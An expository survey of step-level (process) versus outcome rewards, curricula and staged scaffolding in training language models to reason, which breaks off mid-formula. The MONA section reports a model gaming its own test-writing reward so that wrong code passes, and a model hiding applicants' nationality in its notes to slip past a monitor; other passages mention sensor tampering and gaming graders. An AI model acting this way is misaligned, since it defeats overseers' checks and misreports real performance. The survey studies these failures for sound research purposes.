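# Rewarding Reasoning Steps and Withdrawing Help in Stages: Does It Teach Language Models to Reason?

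## Step rewards, staged training and what would count as reasoning

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Many current models write out their working, called the trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. The same program produces both the trace and the answer, and each new token can depend on everything before it.

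Developers can improve traces with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. The grader can score only the final answer, or it can score each step. Developers can also help the model during training, for example by supplying the first half of a solution, and withdraw that help as the model improves. Advocates hope this training produces models that reason, but it may only produce text that resembles reasoning and happens to reach the right answer.

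Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. It also recounts how quickly opinion has swung on whether models reason. Researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Soon such models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. These successes rule out some low estimates of what the models can do, but they don't settle whether the models reason, because a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

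### How a reward changes the model

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in the standard vocabulary of the field. The state *s* is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The action *a* is the next token. The policy π is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. One complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the model in training, is a rollout. After the rollout the algorithm shifts the model's parameters in the direction

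Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) · R(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

averaged over many rollouts. The first factor is the direction that would make token aₜ more probable in the context where it appeared. The second, the return *R*, is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the rollout, with later rewards counting for somewhat less if the developer chooses. So a token followed by a large reward becomes more probable, and practical algorithms compare the return with an expected value, so that a disappointing rollout makes its tokens less probable. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, as Xi and colleagues do.

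The formula does not measure whether a token contributed to the success that followed, so any information about that has to come from the rewards.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In the notation above, it is 1 or 0 at the last token and 0 everywhere else. If a program can check the answer against a known solution, no human needs to grade it, and training with this reward is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call RLVR a promising approach to complex reasoning but note that the conditions under which its gains generalize "remain poorly understood".

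A process reward goes to individual steps of the trace, typically at each line break. The scores come from people or from a process reward model, a second model trained to score steps.

Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64. It strikes out the six in the numerator and the six in the denominator and reports 1/4. The answer is correct, so the outcome reward is 1. Without discounting, every token in the rollout has a return of 1, including the tokens that cancel the sixes, and the update makes the model more likely to cancel digits when it sees a similar fraction. But canceling digits is not a valid way to reduce a fraction. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

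*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning false positives, because a grader that looks only at answers counts them as correct. The paper's process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. In an invented example, three steps at 0.99, 0.03 and 0.95 give a score of about 0.03, so one bad step gives the solution a low score even though its final answer is correct.

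Outcome rewards can detect bad rules. The cancelling model earns 0 on 12/24, for example. Striking out a digit that ends the numerator and begins the denominator correctly reduces only four proper fractions with two-digit numbers (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), so a varied set of fractions that share a digit in this way would mostly punish the habit. An outcome reward works against an invalid rule to the extent that the training problems expose it. This protection is weaker for yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss is right half the time. Lightman and colleagues suspect that their set of competition mathematics problems overstates this weakness of outcome rewards.

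Process rewards can also credit a wrong step. Suppose a grader gives 0 to the cancelling step and 1 to the closing line, which does follow from it. A step's return includes the rewards that come after it, so the tokens of the cancelling step still have a return of 1. Dividing top and bottom by 16 would have had a return of 2, but the algorithm learns to prefer division only if some rollout contains it, so that the two can be compared. Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions only up to the first incorrect step, mainly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple, and this also avoids crediting whatever comes after an error. Step-level labels also cost more than known answers and are easier to dispute. Xi and colleagues point out that they need skilled and expensive annotators, and that a model trained on them reflects human preferences, which may not match objective correctness.

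### Curricula and scaffolds

Outcome rewards are also sparse. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one rollout in a thousand earns a reward, so the algorithm rarely has a success to reinforce. Two remedies are to start with easier problems and to give the model help on hard ones.

A curriculum is a planned order in which training material or help appears. In the classic paper, *Curriculum Learning* (2009), Bengio, Louradour and colleagues took the idea from human schooling and from "shaping", in which animal trainers reward successive approximations to a behaviour. They credit an earlier version to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1993 taught a small network a simple grammar by restricting its capacity at first, and they add that Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned his conclusions in 1999.

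Their formal definition starts from the target distribution P(z), the mix of examples that the model should eventually handle. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, training draws from

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

where the weight W_λ(z) lies between 0 and 1. Two conditions make the sequence a curriculum. The entropy of Q_λ must rise, meaning that the examples become more diverse, and no example's weight may ever fall. At the end all weights equal 1 and the model trains on the target itself. In one experiment a network learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles after a first phase with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best when the easy shapes took up half of the maximum training time. A network that trained on both sets together from the start did significantly worse, so the extra images do not explain the gain. What makes an example easy the definition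 does not settle, and Bengio and colleagues left it to the designer.

Later work uses the term "curriculum" more loosely. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, applies it to any scheme that sorts an agent's experience to speed up or improve learning. In work on language models, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* to mean the order in which training problems appear. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses explicit stages to train a model to predict the next step of a proof. Each stage raises the maximum lookahead, roughly how far along the chain of premises the model must search, while still sampling the shorter distances. The next stage begins once the model has trained for at least 200 steps and its accuracy on recent examples has passed a threshold.

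The word scaffold comes from developmental psychology. Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, used "scaffolding" for what a tutor does when helping a child to build a wooden pyramid puzzle that would be "beyond his unassisted efforts". Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that the help must also fade. Support that stays in place is part of how the task gets done, like a calculator, so success with it is no evidence that the learner can do the task alone. Pea was writing about software for school science, and he worried that pupils who fill in its templates might be "parroting" the forms of scientific thinking. He compared them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's subtle cues. Pupils would have to work without the tool to show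 whether they had learned the thinking itself. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, cautions that the 1976 paper described a practice and does not by itself show that fading help teaches better than other methods.

In language model training, a scaffold is help that the model gets during training but not at test time. Xi and colleagues, for example, give the model most of a correct solution and let it write only the end. Once it succeeds, they supply less of the solution, moving towards giving it only the problem. The reward always depends on the final answer, but since the supplied part is correct, any mistake must be in the short part the model wrote.

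This staged help does not fit the 2009 definition. A problem with half its solution attached never occurs in the target distribution, so its P(z) is 0 and no weight can bring it into training. Schedules that phase out easy problems altogether do not fit either, because Bengio and colleagues' weights can only rise. Parashar et al. (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, report that easy tasks matter early on but that fading them out is essential to prevent overfitting. Evidence for ordering problems well is therefore not automatically evidence for withdrawing help, even though papers call both a curriculum.

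### Four questions to ask of a trained model

The distinction skeptics often draw between reasoning and mere pattern matching is hard to test as it stands, because following a rule of inference also involves recognizing a pattern. Four narrower questions can be tested, and a model can succeed on one and fail on another.

A trace is valid if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The trace that cancels the sixes is invalid, whatever its answer. A person can check validity by reading the trace, without any access to the inside of the model. For the same reason, a valid trace is weak evidence about how the model arrived at its answer.

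A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may have seen 16/64 = 1/4 so often in training that it would give that answer whatever working came before it. To test this, an experimenter can edit the line that cancels the 6s and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using that line, and the trace may be faithful even though its reasoning is invalid. But the edit shows only that something in the line affected the answer, possibly a single digit.

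An out-of-distribution test checks whether the skill holds on problems that differ from the training problems in a specified way. For a model trained on 16/64 and the three similar fractions where cancelling a shared digit happens to give the right answer, 12/24 is such a test. It matters which difference is tested, because success with new numbers does not guarantee success with longer solutions.

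Can the model answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals? Here the background is a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates with aspirin:

- Association, written P(Y | X = x), is about what tends to occur with what. How often do I take an aspirin when I have a headache?
- Intervention, written P(Y | do(X = x)), is about the result of setting X from outside. If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?
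- A counterfactual, written P(Y_x | X = x′, Y = y′), is about a particular case that has already turned out one way. I took nothing and the headache stayed; would it have subsided had I taken an aspirin?

Answers at different levels can easily differ. If people take aspirin mainly for their worst headaches, those who take it may suffer longer than those who don't, even though the drug helps. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the general result that, without further causal knowledge, no amount of data or model capacity yields P(Y | do(X)) from P(Y | X) alone. It also claims that any apparent causal reasoning in such a model must come from regularities in its training data and not from genuine understanding. That inference seems too strong for language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments and statements about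 what causes what, which is the further knowledge the theorem allows for. Whether a given model can use this knowledge has to be tested. Lu and colleagues, for instance, study training with checkable answers on questions from all three levels.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that people often interpret association as pattern matching, which is perhaps the most precise meaning of the phrase. It doesn't cover every case, because reducing a fraction correctly takes no knowledge of causes. A model could fail on the aspirin example and still reason soundly about arithmetic. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) connects causal reasoning to arithmetic by treating the calculation behind a problem as a small causal model. Changing one input is then a counterfactual. If the numerator had been 26 instead of 16, cancelling the sixes would give 2/4, but the correct value would be 13/32. Other changes, such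 as adding an irrelevant sentence, have no counterpart in Pearl's scheme.

### Three meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" has three senses in this literature. It can describe the subject matter, as when a model answers questions about the effects of aspirin. It can describe the trace, as when the written steps actually cause the answer. It can also describe a curriculum that teaches each skill after the skills it depends on. A curriculum could be causal in this third sense without including any questions about causes, for example if it taught geometry in order of prerequisites.

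*CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) combines the first and last of these. It trains small models for tasks such as clinical diagnosis, and first corrects errors in identifying evidence, then errors about the mechanism, then errors in the conclusion. Zhang, Wang and Liu use "causal reasoning" to mean attributing an outcome to a cause through documented mechanisms, and they state that it is "not interventional or counterfactual inference". *CausalFlip* (2026) also concerns causal questions, but its training schedule removes written reasoning steps from the training signal, starting with the earliest. This schedule withdraws support in an order that does not come from the causal structure of the problem.

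"Causal curriculum learning" has no accepted definition, so a good result for one of the methods described here is not evidence for the others. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, use a causal diagram to choose practice tasks whose optimal decisions carry over to the target task. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare tasks by estimating, from the agent's interactions, how much their underlying causal models differ. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) can arrange its training material in blocks drawn from a library of causal models. In *From Child's Play to AI*, children and learning agents develop a "causal curriculum" for themselves as they work up through the levels of a video game towards one they cannot yet solve.

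## Arguments and theorems about step rewards and staged training

Before any experiment, advocates of step rewards and staged help had reasons to expect them to work, some concerning safety more than accuracy. All of these reasons depend on conditions that real training may not meet.

### Supervising the process

In 2022 Ought, the organization behind the research assistant Elicit, argued that developers should supervise how an AI system works instead of what results it gets. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason. In one of its examples, a system would review the literature on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. It would clarify the question, search for studies, check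 whether each one was a randomized trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarize the rest. People could demonstrate or grade each of these small tasks separately.

Ought gave two reasons for rewarding the process instead of the outcome. First, some outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a vaccine policy over several decades. Second, if developers reward an outcome measure, a sufficiently capable system will eventually find ways to raise it without achieving what they wanted, for instance by tampering with sensors. Rewarding only the process avoids this because there is no outcome measure to game.

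Neither reason applies fully to mathematics problems with known answers, because the outcome is available at once and the model can't tamper with the answer key. A model can still reach the right answer by a bad route, as the model that cancels the sixes in 16/64 does. The argument is stronger for proofs and open research questions, which may have no short answer to check.

The plan also requires splitting a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and Ought recognized that further training can easily undo such a split. A developer who starts with meaningful components can almost always improve the overall score by training them jointly, but the components may then no longer do what their names suggest. For example, MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go, has a component that looks like a model of the game, but joint training only requires that component to help pick good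 moves. Ought hoped that process-based systems could prevent this by rejecting changes that make a component's role less clear. A commenter on Ought's post asked why anyone running such a system would add that rule, given the pressure to improve results.

Critics of process supervision object, more basically, that every step a model prints is itself an outcome. In the iron review, a person can read the line that rejects a trial as biased but can't read the computation that produced it. Rewarding that line supervises the trace but leaves open whether the trace is faithful. Ought wanted to keep each unreadable component small so that less could be hidden, and a single large model that writes every step of a long solution falls short of that ideal.

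A model can also game a grader's opinion, because training favours steps the grader rates highly, including steps that look better than they are. So removing the outcome measure moves the problem to the grader. That may still be an improvement, since misleading a grader about one line seems less dangerous than tampering with sensors in the world.

Steps are also hard to grade well. Someone who has not followed a project may be unable to tell which of many sensible-looking steps would advance it. For example, if the model proposes looking up the dose in one of the iron trials, the value of that step depends on what information the model already has, which the grader can't see. Careful grading could take nearly as much work as the project itself, and a good step gets no reward if no grader understands why it is good. This objection seems strong for research but weak for school arithmetic.

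The critics grant one benefit of having a grader judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out. If training uses only that judgment, it cannot reinforce the action for a harmful consequence that later raises the score.

### MONA and the flow of reward between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method around this benefit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *t* to maximize

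r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and adds a forecast:

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training optimizes only the reward for the current step, so any longer-range planning has to come from the overseer's estimate. That estimate must not depend on what happened after the action. Otherwise the later consequences would re-enter the reward, and Farquhar and colleagues show that the model can then exploit the reward again.

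In the fractions example, the cancelling step received credit for the 1 that the grader gave to the closing line. If each line counted as a step under MONA, the cancelling step would receive only its own 0.

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases, each an input and the desired output, and earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct. It then wrote code and earned a reward based on those tests. The first reward did not depend on how well the tests covered the problem, so the model could earn both rewards with code that was wrong. For example, if the problem asked for a program that recognizes prime numbers, the model could test only 4, 6, 8 and 9. All four tests would be correct, but a program that always answers "not prime" would pass them.

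With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model found loopholes of this kind. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that were not used in training. MONA did not reward the test-writing step for making the later coding step easy. The measured reward was lower, but the code did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds.

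The ordinary training in this comparison also used a reward at every step. The experiment therefore shows that step rewards can fail when the model can gain reward by using an early step to corrupt the evaluation of a later one. It doesn't show that step rewards work better than outcome rewards. A "step" in MONA ends only when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it is longer than a line of a trace. A long trace with a single reward at the end counts as one step, and MONA doesn't supervise the lines inside it.

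A second experiment relates more closely to whether reasoning traces are faithful. The model reviewed loan applications in which nationality helped predict the result, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the model's notes. Ordinary training led the model to encode the nationality secretly in the notes and use it for the decision. MONA removed the incentive to do this because the notes no longer received any of the reward for the decision.

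Farquhar and colleagues also prove that their method removes any incentive to control later states and rewards. The proof is short because later rewards no longer appear in the objective. The method still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer, and it doesn't prevent high rewards for single actions that deserve low ones, such as flattering the user. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognize in advance. For that reason, they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

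### Finding the step that failed

The most common argument for step rewards is that they help with credit assignment, which means working out which action deserves the credit or blame for a result. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. Its outcome reward is 0, the same as for a solution that was wrong from the first line, so the training update can't distinguish the six good steps from the bad one. A grader who marks step seven as wrong assigns the blame directly.

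Outcome rewards can also identify good steps when averaged over many rollouts, because good steps appear in successful solutions more often than bad ones. But the difference may be tiny. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right half the time and needs all ten. A rollout succeeds with probability 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, if its first step is right, and with probability 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm has to detect that difference among many failures, whereas a grade on the first step would be 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong.

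*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not need vastly more data than learning from step-by-step rewards.

Their learner has a fixed collection of *n* recorded attempts, each *H* steps long, and can't make new ones. With process supervision, the records include the reward for every step. With outcome supervision, they include only the total *R*, which is the sum of the step rewards. The learner can try to recover the missing step rewards by regression. From *M* candidate reward functions it picks the r̂ that minimizes

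Σ (r̂(τ) − R)²

over the recorded attempts τ, where r̂(τ) is the sum of the estimated step rewards along an attempt. It can then pass these estimates to any algorithm that expects real step rewards. The danger is that estimates which fit the recorded attempts may be wrong for the new policy π that the algorithm produces. Jia and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most about

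H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / n)

up to a constant factor. The error is the gap between the policy's true expected total reward and the total that the estimates predict for it. It shrinks as *n* grows, and the number of steps enters only as a power.

Everything else depends on *C*, which measures how well the records cover what the new policy does. *C* is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the probability that the new policy gets there and the probability that the recording policy did. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the recorded choices were random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state is just the step number, the new policy makes each choice with probability 1 and the recording policy made it with probability 1/2, so *C* is 2. For whole attempts the ratio is 1,024, because the recording policy produced the all-first-option attempt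 with probability 1/1,024. Earlier reasoning suggested that the data needed for outcome supervision had to grow with the whole-attempt ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that it grows only with *C* and some powers of *H*.

### Why the step errors cannot hide

The proof must account for errors that cancel. For example, the regression might overrate step two by 0.3 and underrate step five by 0.3. The total would still be right on the recorded attempts, but the estimate for a policy that took step two and avoided step five would be badly wrong.

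This cannot happen because different routes lead to the same state. Suppose two common routes meet at a state, and the estimates are 0.3 too high on one route and 0.3 too low on the other. To hide both errors, the rest of the attempt would have to subtract 0.3 after the first route and add 0.3 after the second. But what happens after a state depends only on that state, so the same continuations follow both routes. Some recorded totals must therefore come out wrong, and the error would have shown up in the regression.

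An error can stay hidden only if it is nearly the same on every common route into a state and the continuation always cancels it. The error then also cancels when the new policy passes through that state. States without this property must be rare in the records, and the new policy can reach them at most *C* times as often as the records do. Jia and colleagues avoid a factor that grows exponentially by applying this argument layer by layer through the *H* steps.

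### What the theorem leaves open

In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so once two traces differ, they never reach the same state again. In the example with ten choices, the last state would record all of them, and *C* would rise from 2 to 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level language models. The formal comparison still holds because the standard guarantees for process supervision use the same *C*, but both guarantees may require an impractical amount of data. The theorem doesn't show which method would do better with the data a developer has.

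Even where coverage is good, "up to polynomial factors" allows large differences. To keep the error at a given level, *n* must grow with H³, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. The theorem also requires a fixed set of records, whereas most reinforcement learning for reasoning samples new rollouts as the model changes. The regression step is not part of the usual training either. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards do better in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes.

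That conclusion rests on a theorem in which the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so the step rewards only break down a total that the learner already receives. Labels for valid steps can add information that the total lacks. The trace that cancels the sixes earns an outcome reward of 1 although one of its steps deserves a 0, and regression cannot recover that 0 from the total. The theorem is about earning the total reward efficiently, and a model could do that perfectly with invalid traces if those traces always led to correct answers.

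The same qualification applies to another result in the paper, on deriving step rewards from outcomes. Developers can have a helper model continue from each step many times and estimate its chance of success from how often it reaches the correct answer. They can then reward the step with that chance, or with the change in it since the previous step, which is called the advantage. An invented two-step problem shows the difference. Route A is a rule of thumb that works 80% of the time. Route B is a sound method that always works if done properly, but the helper usually makes a mistake at the second step and succeeds only 20% of the time. The helper picks each route half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 0.5.

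| | Route A | Route B, done properly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after step 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success after step 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total if the reward is the chance | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total if the reward is the change in the chance | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Rewarding the chance of success itself favours the rule of thumb, because it counts a promising position twice. Rewarding changes in that chance avoids this. The changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, and every route has the same starting chance, so the route with the highest total is also the best route. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds for the advantage of any helper policy. They also construct a problem where rewarding the chance itself leads to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

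The advantage is a sound way to spread an outcome reward over the steps, but it can reward invalid steps. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, but it gets a positive advantage because it raises the chance of a correct answer, 1/4. The advantage also depends on what happens after the step, which MONA excludes from the step's reward.

### Does outcome training favour shortcuts?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion from Jia and colleagues. They claim that outcome rewards push models towards shortcuts and that step rewards shut the shortcuts out. Their setup divides each problem into the structure needed to derive the answer, *C* (a feature of the problem here, not the coverage ratio), and a shortcut *S* that goes with the right answer only in the training data. They make two assumptions about training:

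- Once *S* is known, *C* adds nothing to the prediction of the reward. In symbols, R ⊥ C | S.
- *S* is much easier to learn than *C*.

Under these assumptions, they argue, outcome training ends with an internal representation that depends almost entirely on *S* and holds no further information about *C*. The error on new problems is at least (1 − η)·δ, where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with proper reasoning and δ is the minimum loss on the types where it fails. This bound doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so more data of the same kind won't help.

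The fractions show how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. A training set containing only the four fractions on which cancelling works meets the first assumption, and repeating them a million times would not expose the mistake. Adding 12/24 and similar cases breaks that assumption, so the theorem no longer applies. The theorem is useful for stating when outcome rewards fail, but it doesn't show that real training sets are like the four fractions.

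The second assumption is doubtful for language models. Chen and colleagues define how hard a feature is to learn by the number of examples needed from a random starting point, but reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. If that model can already divide the numerator and denominator by 16, the valid method may be no harder to reinforce than the shortcut. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may weaken when the shortcut is hard to learn or the valid method is simple.

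Even if both assumptions hold, the proof establishes less than the paper's language suggests. By definition, a representation that depends only on *S* contains no extra information about *C*. To argue that training produces such a representation, the paper relies on a general tendency of gradient-based training to find simple solutions. Chen and colleagues describe the formula behind this argument as a conceptual stand-in for the actual training loss.

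The theorem about step rewards assumes that a model using the shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps. Under that assumption, the model loses reward at those steps, so the best policy can't use the shortcut. But a model that has memorized 16/64 = 1/4 could also learn to write "divide both by 16" before giving the memorized answer. Every step would pass, and the trace would be valid but not faithful. Step rewards can usefully exclude shortcuts that leave visible errors, but the theorem doesn't rule out shortcuts accompanied by valid steps.

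Chen and colleagues allow for an imperfect grader as long as the errors it misses differ from the shortcuts the model takes. That condition could hold at the start of training and fail later, because training rewards the model for finding steps that the grader wrongly accepts. Developers similarly worry that grading traces mainly improves how they look.

The paper reports much better results with process supervision on problems that changed the rules of arithmetic, but it doesn't describe the training data or the source of the step labels, so the result is hard to connect to the theorem.

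The two papers reach different conclusions but are compatible. Jia and colleagues assume that the records cover what the new policy will do, and measure success on the same kind of task. Chen and colleagues assume that the training problems do not distinguish the shortcut from the reasoning, and measure success on problems that differ from the training ones. A learner could meet the conditions of both theorems, earn nearly all the available reward on the four fractions, and still fail on 12/24.

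### How staged help can save attempts

Staged help makes a model more likely to find a solution at all. On the ten-step problem, a model with an even chance of getting each step right has about a 0.001 chance of solving the whole problem from the start, or one success in 1,024 attempts on average. If the trainer supplies the first nine steps, the chance rises to 0.5, and the model needs two attempts on average.

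Suppose training then makes the tenth step reliable. The trainer supplies only eight steps, and the chance of success is still about 0.5, since only the ninth step is new. Getting one success at each of ten such stages takes about 20 attempts in total. Real training needs many successes at every stage, which raises the totals both with and without stages, but training in stages still takes fewer attempts. That advantage depends on the model keeping what it has learned. If practice taught it nothing, its chance of success would be 0.25 with eight steps supplied and 0.001 with none.

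*Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If learning the full task directly takes *N* samples, and each of *L* stages takes only the *L*-th root of *N*, the stages together take L·N^(1/L). With N = 1,024 and L = 10, that is 20 samples. The total follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to show that some learner can complete each stage with so few samples.

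They do so for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. At each step, the network chooses one of roughly *d* items to read and combines it with its current result. In their main example, the input is a string of *d* bits, and the answer is whether *k* secret positions, which the network has to find, contain an odd number of ones. Before training, the network is equally likely to choose any item, so its chance of picking the whole sequence correctly falls by a factor of about *d* with each additional step.

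Here outcome rewards are misleading as well as rare, because the network's answer is still right half the time when it picks a wrong position. Suppose it picks the first position correctly and has a chance *p* of getting the rest right. Its chance of a reward is then p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2, compared with 1/2 after a wrong first pick. Telling these two chances apart takes on the order of 1/p² attempts. Without help, *p* is tiny when many choices remain. In a curriculum, only one choice is new at each stage, so *p* is about 1/d and a stage takes about d² attempts.

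Bu and colleagues consider two curricula. One starts with the first step of the chain and lengthens the task, and the other supplies most of a correct solution and gradually supplies less of it. They prove that either curriculum needs at most on the order of (k + 1)·d² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Training without a curriculum needs at least on the order of d^(2k+2). In their simulation with eight bits and three secret positions, both curricula succeeded with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million.

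The comparison favors the curricula in several ways. The reward in the curriculum stages can check intermediate results against the correct ones, while direct training checks only the final answer. In the lengthening curriculum, checking intermediate results comes close to process supervision. The second curriculum also needs correct partial solutions to give the model. Much of the saving may therefore come from extra information rather than from presenting the same information in a better order.

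The network can also carry out each operation from the start and only has to learn which inputs to use. Direct training gets a single large update, while the curricula get one update per stage. The lower bound applies only to learners that don't compare examples with each other. For the bit problem, a standard method for solving linear equations finds the secret positions from slightly more than *d* examples, and Bu and colleagues note that their analysis excludes such methods.

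Strict stages may also be unnecessary if the training mixture includes enough easy problems. Bu and colleagues discuss related work on finding paths through graphs, in which a model learned quickly when enough of its training problems were short and almost nothing when all of them were long.

The theorem is about how soon a model finds solutions that earn the reward, and it adds no new protection against shortcuts. In the bit problem, a wrong set of positions fails on half the inputs, so a model needs the right set to reach high accuracy. But cancelling would earn the reward on the four fractions just as reliably if the trainer presented them in stages.

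The saving is also far from exponential on realistic tasks. When Bu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and planning, the curricula beat direct training by only about two percentage points on average. One likely reason is that the untrained model could already solve about 37% of the problems within 256 attempts, so direct training had successes to learn from. The bottleneck in the theorem appears only when successes are almost impossible to find.

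## How reasoning steps are scored

Developers get scores for reasoning steps from human labellers, sampled completions, answer labels, models that write critiques, or programs that check steps. These sources don't all measure the same thing, and some give high scores to invalid steps.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues released the PRM800K dataset alongside their experiments on step and outcome labels. It contains 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. A single model they had adapted from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

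People marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral. Neutral labels cover doubtful cases, such as a step that is technically valid but misleading, and developers can later count these as good or bad. So even human labels measure more than validity. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model learned to predict these labels at the end of each step.

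Labelling PRM800K was expensive, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that their current best scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these had to contain a mistake the scorer had missed. In a smaller simulation, where a large scorer replaced the human labellers, this selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. But the trace that cancels the sixes in 16/64 ends in the right answer, so solutions like it would rarely be chosen. PRM800K therefore probably gives a scorer few examples of the errors that outcome rewards miss.

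### Monte Carlo estimates

Math-Shepherd, a method that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the labellers with a helper model. The helper completes the solution several times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 completions are correct, the score is 0.75. A very lenient variant scores the step 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight completions, a bad step whose completions succeed only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of scoring 1.

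Sampling from every step is slow. OmegaPRM, which Liangchen Luo and colleagues introduced the same year, finds the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. Four rounds of sampling are enough for a 16-step solution with a wrong answer. The first round samples completions from step 8. If some reach the correct answer, OmegaPRM looks for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half.

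Once the trace has cancelled the sixes in 16/64 and written 1/4, it only has to report the answer, so nearly every completion reaches 1/4 and the invalid step scores close to 1. More completions would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 0, because it measures progress toward the answer, not validity. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of process reward models in general, that their scores show whether a step could lead to a correct answer rather than whether the step is correct.

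The estimate also depends on the helper. If the helper is weak, sound methods that it can't finish score too low. A strong helper may correct a mistake, which raises the score of the invalid step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) proposes labels that train models to find errors better than Monte Carlo labels do. But these labels also give higher scores to steps that move the model towards the correct answer, so cancelling the sixes would presumably still score well.

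### Scores from answer labels

PRIME, a method from Ganqu Cui and colleagues (2025), needs neither step labels nor extra completions. It trains a scoring model to predict whether whole solutions are correct and derives a score for each token from it:

rₜ = β · log [ π_φ(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) ]

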